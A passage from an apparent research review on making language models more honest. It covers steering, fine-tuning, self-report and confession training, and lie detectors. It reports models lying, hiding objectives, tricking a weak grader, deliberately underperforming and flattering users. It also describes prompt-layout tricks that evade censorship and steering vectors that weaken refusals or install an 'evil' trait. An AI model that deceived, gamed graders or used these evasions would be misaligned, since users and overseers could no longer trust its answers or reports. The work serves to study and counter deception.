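Some methods that had nothing to do with honesty also made the Qwen models more truthful. For few-shot prompting, the researchers began the prompt with 16 TruthfulQA questions and the model's own correct answers, expecting it to continue the pattern of truthful answers. The honesty score rose notably, but it also did so when the examples were random chat conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues infer that most of the benefit comes from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, perhaps because censorship training mostly used single questions. The benefit shrank at 32 examples.

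Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful about censored topics, although honesty data worked better. Training on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, brought no improvement, which is evidence against the idea that almost any further training weakens the censorship. The original answers may instead have passed on some tendencies of the Western model that wrote them.

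Some of the most effective techniques change the layout of the prompt so that the model no longer responds as its usual assistant character. These may also work by evading the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. One technique of this kind had succeeded in earlier studies on models built to keep secrets but lowered honesty here, so results on such models do not always carry over.

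The same two approaches worked on much larger models. With 16 examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9, and the share of its answers containing a lie fell from 37.6% to 13.1%. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose less, from 27.1 to 50.5. Changing the prompt's layout raised the scores to 82.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 75.6 for Qwen3.5-397B. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering or fine-tuning on models of this size.

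Adding random noise to the smaller models' activations had so little effect that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Steering towards truthfulness therefore probably did more than disrupt the models. However, the noise changed with every token, which makes it a weaker control than a fixed random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

Weakening a censored model's concealment and making the model more honest can produce the same answer about Tiananmen Square, but they should produce different answers elsewhere. A model that has only lost its censorship would still deny its own mistakes if a system prompt told it to, whereas a more honest model would be more likely to admit them. The Anthropic study comes closer to testing this difference because its fine-tuning improved average honesty across settings in which lying had different causes.

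### Whether models trained to lie know the truth

A method can restore honesty only if the model still represents the truth. Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise this problem with existing tests for detecting deception. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, takes up one of their examples, a model that has learned to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false.

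In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to lie. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators had usually checked that a model made the false statement, but not that it consistently believed otherwise. Many had built the models to test auditing methods, which required only the behaviour.

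This complicates comparisons between steering and fine-tuning. Suppose training has convinced a model that the sky is green. A perfect honesty vector would leave the answer unchanged, because the model now represents "green" as true. Fine-tuning might restore "blue" by undoing the earlier training. It would then score higher on an honesty test, even though it had corrected a false belief rather than a lie. This doubt applies to the three settings in the Anthropic comparison that used models trained to lie, though those models may still have believed something other than what they said.

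Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and checked that the reasoning contained the hidden belief. If a model writes that the sky is blue and then tells the user it is green, that is strong evidence of a lie. The method can miss beliefs that never appear in the reasoning, because reasoning models don't always write down their reasons, as Anthropic reported in 2025.

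The censored Qwen3 models often state falsehoods in reply to neutral questions, so some of their censored answers would count as sincere under MASK's definition of belief. However, their answers include the facts after training on unrelated subjects, and the larger model can usually pick out its own false answers when asked to judge them as if another model had written them. This shows that the models hold much of the information, but not that every false answer is a lie.

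### "Do not lie" and "be honest"

A model can obey "do not lie" by refusing to answer, but it can obey "tell the user everything relevant" only by giving the information. The first instruction corresponds to removing a behaviour and the second to installing one, so comparing them would provide direct evidence about the supposed asymmetry between the two.

The honesty prompts in the censorship study do not provide a clean comparison of positive instructions and prohibitions, because they also differed in length, wording and the role they assigned to the model. Of the five prompts, the best for Qwen3-32B combined both forms: "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." The best for the smaller model told it to act as a neutral encyclopedia and contained no prohibition.

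Research on simpler instructions shows how prohibitions can fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested 2,500 prompts that told Qwen2.5-7B not to use a particular word. The ban usually made the word less likely when the model obeyed, but when the model disobeyed, the ban had reduced the word's probability much less or not at all, and in 27% of failures had increased it. The model also failed more often, on average, when the rest of the prompt led strongly towards the forbidden word. An instruction not to lie may be less likely to backfire in this way, because it usually doesn't mention the false statement, whereas a ban on a word mentions that word.

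The effects of other differences between instructions can also easily be mistaken for effects of negative wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave models logically related instructions that called for an exact count. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive instruction, but another did about as well as the positive one. In a further test on nine models, a longer positive instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and a positive instruction that put the target later lowered it by 18.2 points. Compliance with the worst "avoid" wording was only 2.9 points lower than with that later-target instruction. Most of the apparent harm from a prohibition could therefore come from the length and order of the sentence.

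Neither experiment concerned honesty. A fair test would use two instructions matched for length and position, such as "Tell the truth in every answer" and "Tell no lies in any answer", and would count lies, truthful disclosures and refusals separately. If the prohibition reduced lies mainly by increasing refusals, the model would lie less without disclosing more of what it knows.

### Training models to report on themselves

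*Representation Tuning* (2024) was an early attempt to put honesty into the weights by another method. Its model tuned for dishonesty endorsed common misconceptions more readily than a model conventionally fine-tuned on false answers. This is evidence that the method can install dishonesty, but not that it can install honesty. The project also used morally ambiguous questions, because simple factual questions give a narrow view of a model's honesty.

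Later work trained models to admit what they had done. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 conversations about simple facts. In each, the model gives an answer that may be wrong, then reports truthfully on it when the user asks. They call this method self-report fine-tuning.

They then gave the model a hidden objective in longer tasks and questioned it afterwards. The trained model's answers revealed whether it had such an objective with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. (F1 combines how many hidden objectives the questioning finds with how few false alarms it raises, and 1 is perfect.) The trained model also disclosed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original disclosed none. When the researchers added decoy objectives to mislead the questioner, the method still worked in three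 of four tasks.

The honesty the model learned on trivia questions extended to its hidden aims, which is a considerable generalisation. But the training did not stop the model from pursuing those aims. It only changed what the model said about its conduct when questioned, so someone still has to question it to learn about them.

The result also depended on including wrong answers in the training. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers half the time while also training it to admit them. When they left out the wrong answers, self-report training had almost no effect. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted every error when asked these follow-up questions, so there was no dishonesty to correct.

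Fine-tuning a model to be honest seems to require examples in which it would otherwise have lied. Anthropic's data provides these, because each conversation has a system prompt that pushes the model to deceive. Alpaca consists of ordinary requests, which are unlikely to make a model lie. The gain from training the censored models on Alpaca is therefore more likely to come from weakened censorship than from a stronger habit of honesty.

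In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues train a model to report on its own answer in a separate confession. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to state whether it followed the instructions. Another model rewards the confession for accuracy. The researchers hope that a model can be candid in the confession even if other rewards have taught it to mislead in the answer.

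The gains are hard to interpret as gains in honesty. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and the team found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after. The improvement may come from more thorough reports. On some tests, the model also confessed slightly more often when it had done nothing wrong, as expected if longer reports mention more possible faults.

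Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a model learned during training to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words. While this deception became more common, the model's confessions came to admit the wrong word count in nearly every case. The team did not run the same training without rewards for confession, so it is unclear whether the rewards kept the confessions honest. The result is still encouraging because nobody had set out to teach the model to deceive.

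Anthropic tried and failed to give models a separate channel for honest answers. The team trained models to put truthful statements inside a marked block, sometimes in a distinctive style. In some versions, it also trained the model to lie about the same questions in its main answer. None of these versions beat making the whole assistant more honest and then asking it to respond in the block. The block often repeated the lies the model had learned to tell in its ordinary answers.

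### Adapters that can be scaled or reversed

Fine-tuning usually gives a model a trait at a fixed strength. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) makes the strength adjustable. It fine-tunes two adapters from the same starting model. One learns the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a direction in the space of weights:

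w = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

The model then runs with W' = W + k·w, where W is the original weights and k serves as the coefficient. If training for the wanted behaviour changes two weights by 3 and 2, and training for the opposite changes them by −1 and 2, then w = (4, 0). The second weight drops out because both kinds of training changed it equally. Setting k to 0.5 adds half of w, and setting it to −1 subtracts w.

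Adding a direction to a model's weights improved its behaviour on two tasks. When questions contained misleading hints from the user, it raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 76% without lowering ordinary accuracy, whereas activation steering with a similar effect made the model worse at answering. In the other task, fine-tuning on mathematics had left a model responding safely to only about 30% of harmful requests. Adding a weight direction for refusal brought this back to about 90% and preserved the gain in mathematics.

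These figures amount to 29% and 86% of the possible improvement. The larger gain came where the model had lost a trait it once had, which matches the pattern for honesty under pressure. But the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and neither one tests whether a model tells the truth when it has a reason to lie.

The same arithmetic can install a bad trait. With an "evil" direction, the model gave evil answers to 90% of a set of ethical questions while still scoring 70% on MMLU. A reversible honesty adapter would carry the same risk, since anyone who could load it could also change its sign.

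In weight arithmetic, the reversal comes only from subtraction, so a coefficient of −1 may not change behaviour as much as a coefficient of +1. Clark's method makes reversal part of the training objective.

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to describe behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning. An adapter can also be moved from one model to another, and it worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. Like self-report training, the adapter makes a model disclose a behaviour without removing it. This may be more useful to an auditor than a general increase in honesty, because the auditor can load the adapter for an inspection and leave the deployed model unchanged.

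## Tests of whether a change in one trait carries over to another

Most of the evidence that steering and fine-tuning make models lie less comes from interventions that researchers designed for honesty. Many other interventions target hallucination, and a transfer test can show whether they also improve honesty. Researchers build an intervention from examples of one trait, leave it unchanged, and measure its effect on another. For steering, they fix the vector, layer and coefficient in advance, because adjusting them for the second trait might produce a setting that reduced lying only by luck.

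Some transfer seems plausible. Models learn from writers who tend to be careful or careless whatever the subject, so a model might represent reliability in general, and strengthening that representation could reduce both fabrication and lying. But transfer may be limited, because a model that invents a source usually lacks the answer, while a model that lies has it. In the honesty experiments, the vector that made a badly trained Llama more honest left at least half of its misaligned answers in place, which is one sign of limited transfer.

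### What would justify extending hallucination results to honesty

The most direct test would be to build a vector from invented and accurate answers and add it to a model that is under pressure to lie about things it knows. If the model then evades the question instead of lying, the vector has probably only made it more likely to decline to answer, as many hallucination vectors do. If the model answers truthfully, it has become more honest under pressure.

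If an honesty vector reduced hallucination, that would suggest a shared mechanism. The result would be more convincing if random vectors of the same length had much less effect, if reversing the vector made the model lie more, and if the result held in several models. It would not show that existing methods for reducing hallucination also improve honesty.

### Side effects of steering against hallucination

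In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B against refusal, bias or hallucination, then measured the other behaviours, using 18 datasets in all. Of their five steering methods, two ablate a direction and three add a vector. For each combination of model, method and target, they chose the layer and coefficient that worked best on the target, excluding any setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much.

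Two kinds of hallucination were treated separately. Intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text in the prompt, as when a model answers a question that the passage leaves open. Extrinsic hallucination is an invented fact with no support in the prompt or the training data, and it was tested with questions based on Wikipedia.

They measured success on the target as a share of the headroom. For the side effects on other behaviours, which they call entanglement, they squared each change, averaged the squares and took the square root:

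entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − original score)²)

If one score falls by 6 points and another rises by 2, the entanglement is √((36 + 4)/2), or about 4.5 points. Squaring removes the direction of the changes, so they also calculated the share of the squared total that came from harmful changes, which is 36/40, or 90%, in this example. The table gives the average side effects of steering against hallucination.

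| Behaviour measured | Entanglement (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 6.9 | 90% |
| Social behaviour, including sycophancy | 4.2 | 62% |
| Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 3.1 | 61% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 70% |

The row on misconceptions and paraphrases comes closest to measuring honesty. It combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model alters a user's opinion when asked to reword it. If steering against hallucination made models more honest, these scores should mostly have risen, but more than half of the squared change was for the worse. However, neither test measures whether a model lies under pressure.

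The figure for social behaviour combines sycophancy with favouring certain brands, claiming human qualities and encouraging users to keep talking, so it does not show how sycophancy alone changed. Each of these tests has about 110 prompts, so a change of 4.2 points amounts to fewer than five answers. The tests showed a much larger effect when Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal. Entanglement with social behaviour was then 12.9 points, almost all of it harmful, and sycophancy was among the habits that got worse.

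Steering often barely reduced hallucination itself, which limits what the experiment can show about whether hallucination shares a mechanism with honesty. It had almost no effect on extrinsic hallucination in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, two methods improved accuracy by about half, but from a very low level. No steered model scored much above 15% on the questions used to choose the settings.

Even the two kinds of hallucination did not reliably decrease together. Two methods reduced extrinsic hallucination (inventing facts) in Llama, both by adding a vector. The vector computed as the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers increased intrinsic hallucination (being unfaithful to a supplied document), while the vector for the direction along which the examples varied most reduced it. A test that measured only invented facts would not detect the harm done by the first vector.

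Other side effects varied between models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. Across the models, hallucination steering caused political shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target generally reduced side effects, but Llama still became more biased, less moral and more likely to comply with harmful requests when Siu and colleagues steered it this way against intrinsic hallucination.

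They also tried the reverse, steering towards commonsense morality and measuring hallucination. Morality improved by up to 21.2% in Llama. Two of the methods that improved morality also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but they increased extrinsic hallucination and bias. Improving one good trait can therefore make another worse, even when both seem to be part of being a trustworthy assistant.

### Sycophancy and common misconceptions

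The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* gave an early hint that sycophancy and untruthfulness share a direction. Its steering vector came from 5,000 pairs of answers to questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. In one question, a doctoral student says that private companies have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The two answers in each pair differ only in whether they side with the user.

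The post's author added this sycophancy vector at layer 29 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and in other runs subtracted it, while the model answered TruthfulQA questions, which don't include a user's opinion to agree with. Overall, adding the vector lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score. For example, the model stated that fortune cookies came from China, "of course", when the vector was added, but replied that nobody knows for sure when it was subtracted. The author's explanation was that flattering a user and repeating a misconception both depend on modelling what people believe, as opposed to what is true.

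Commenters raised two doubts. The first was that TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literal truth, so almost any vector might switch the model from one to the other. One commenter suggested checking this by comparing the sycophancy vector with vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as love and hate. Another wondered whether the vector only changed how much the model attended to earlier text. The author thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed away from the model's representations of words such as "truth" and "honesty". It is still odd that the vector affected TruthfulQA more strongly than it affected a set of questions written to elicit sycophancy.

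In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) cite later work in which sycophancy vectors had only a weak effect on TruthfulQA. Their own experiments suggest why the link might be weaker in current assistants. They trained probes on models' activations to separate true statements from false ones, then tested whether the probes could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers a different one.

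The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Probes trained on true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw pretrained versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to separate sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood. The 2023 experiment used a raw pretrained model, so it may have found a shared direction that is much weaker in the models people use.

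### One truth direction or several

In their main experiment, Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of right and wrong conduct. A probe trained on one kind generally worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, which is close to chance. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations.

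A probe trained on all of these kinds together worked well on each of them. They therefore share a direction, even though training on one kind alone does not find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specific truth directions, and that when a probe fails to transfer, researchers may simply have found a specific one.

The general direction was useful for detection but not for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, and steering seldom turned a wrong answer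 into a right one.

Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy harmed factual answers even more than steering along the general direction did. This is only weak evidence against the 2023 finding, because the way the sycophancy direction was built made transfer unlikely. The researchers first removed the directions that sycophancy shared with other kinds of falsehood, so what remained had little that could help with facts. An ordinary sycophancy vector would keep those shared directions.

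Other researchers have taken the angles between directions as evidence against a common mechanism. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that truth directions from different tasks were almost at right angles. Ying and colleagues object that cosine, the usual measure of angle, treats every dimension of the activations alike, although activations hardly vary along most of them.

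Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they would rank most examples in much the same order because both give the first number the same weight, and most of the variation is in that number. If we weight each dimension by its variance, the similarity becomes (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

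Two directions can work alike as detectors but differ as steering vectors, since adding (1, 3) to an activation moves it to a different place than adding (1, −3). Weighted similarity therefore cannot replace steering with one trait's vector and measuring another trait.

None of these experiments steered with a hallucination vector and then measured lying. The closest evidence is the link Gao and colleagues found between hallucination neurons and sycophancy, but that link may reflect compliance rather than honesty.

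### Lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie

If all lies had a common internal sign, a detector trained on some kinds of lie should recognise others. Hopkins and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. In 12 settings, the models denied abilities they had, abandoned correct answers to please a user, contradicted known facts, or gave false accounts of how they had reached an answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie to judge whether the model in a transcript had lied, then tested them on the other half.

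Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but AUROC on new kinds reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap between trained and new kinds.

The detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. Training them on models falsely denying that they could handle ASCII text helped them recognise a model deliberately playing chess badly, because in both cases the model pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help them detect lies told in a role. This suggests the detectors had learned typical patterns, such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability.

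Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for supposed lies. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. It may not have known that the star influenced it, and so may have made up a reason rather than concealed the real one. Second, other supposed lies may be reflexes, with no plan to mislead. Third, a role may change what the model believes, which would make some of the labels wrong.

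These results are more consistent with those of Ying and colleagues than they first appear. The probe that worked on every kind of falsehood was trained on examples of every kind, whereas Hopkins and colleagues held some kinds out of training. Both results suggest that a detector needs to be trained on examples of each kind of lie it will be used to detect.

The detectors' failure is weaker evidence about steering. The vector that Herbster and colleagues built from reports of failures at work also reduced lying about unrelated facts, so an intervention can transfer even when a detector does not. There may also be a broad concept of lying that fine-tuning did not capture. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked to identify lies.

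### Whether dishonesty spreads during training

Researchers can run a similar test in the opposite direction by training a model in one dishonest habit and checking whether it becomes dishonest in general. In 2026, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out bloggers' gender from their posts. It was wrong about 29% of 400 posts, sometimes after reasoning that pointed to the right answer. The researchers trained one version of the model on its false conclusions and another on its true ones, then tested both on unrelated subjects.

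The version trained on true conclusions and the version trained on false ones changed in nearly the same way. On the censorship questions from Casademunt and colleagues, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's framing fell by about 14 percentage points in both. Further training evidently weakened the censorship regardless of whether the conclusions were true. Gemma 3 27B behaved similarly.

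One objection is that the model may not have known its conclusions were false, in which case it learned a mistake rather than a lie. The researchers therefore selected false conclusions with persuasive arguments and checked the model's activations. For 34 of these conclusions, a probe recovered the correct gender 74% of the time. Training on such answers made the model adopt the government's framing somewhat more often but did not increase lying on MASK.

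This differs from emergent misalignment, where the effects of training on one kind of harmful advice spread to many subjects, and from self-report training, where honesty about trivia extended to hidden aims. A model may more easily connect harmful advice and confessions with a general character than a wrong guess about a stranger's gender, which could pass for an ordinary error. The researchers tried to create that connection by telling the model to play a deceiver, but this had no consistent effect. They suggest that general dishonesty might require longer tasks in which the model keeps information private and repeatedly benefits from concealing it.

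### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually extract steering vectors while the model plays its role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted them again while models played other characters. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed between characters. Probe performance and the effect of steering on the model's behaviour varied with these differences.

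An honesty vector taken from the ordinary assistant might therefore work less well on a model that is playing a role, such as a company's press officer. It could still help, since many MASK prompts assign roles of this kind and the vector from Herbster and colleagues raised honesty on them considerably. A vector taken from the model while it plays the role might work better, but a developer cannot prepare one for every role that users invent.

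When a model playing a character says something false, the role may have changed what the model represents as true, or only what it says. *When role playing do models believe what they say* tests this with historical characters and two kinds of statement that are false today, those that people of the character's era believed and those they did not. A model playing Aristotle should say that the Sun orbits the Earth but reject other false claims about the Sun. If the role changed the model's beliefs, a truth probe would rate the claim that Aristotle accepted as truer than the other false claims.

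In Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning on a persona changed the model's answers but barely changed its internal representation of truth. This is evidence that a role does not always change a model's beliefs. It also suggests that a steering vector that acts only on the representation of truth may do little to stop a model from making statements in character that it already represents as false. A vector built from honest and dishonest answers has a better chance, because it can also affect whether the model's answers match what it represents as true.

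### Refusals weakened by unrelated steering

Steering for one trait can also do harm by weakening a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied this with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in two Qwen models and one Llama model. All three models complied with harmful requests more often when steered, especially when the prompts used tricks to get around refusals.

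In tests by Siu and colleagues, hallucination steering hardly affected refusals, with entanglement of only 0.8 points. But those tests used plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused before steering. A vector could therefore seem safe on such requests and still make a model easier to manipulate.

Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little. Li and Kasneci instead looked, for each vector, for a direction whose removal would restore refusals while keeping the intended effect and not making the model refuse harmless requests. With this correction, compliance with harmful requests fell below the unsteered rate in both Qwen models and to slightly above it in Llama. The steering remained largely effective, so most of the harm came from a part of the vector that was not needed for the intended trait.

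The same correction may be harder to apply to honesty. An honesty vector works partly by making a model disclose what it would otherwise withhold, and refusing a dangerous request also means withholding information. If the same part of the vector increases disclosure and weakens refusals, removing it would restore refusals but make the model somewhat less honest.
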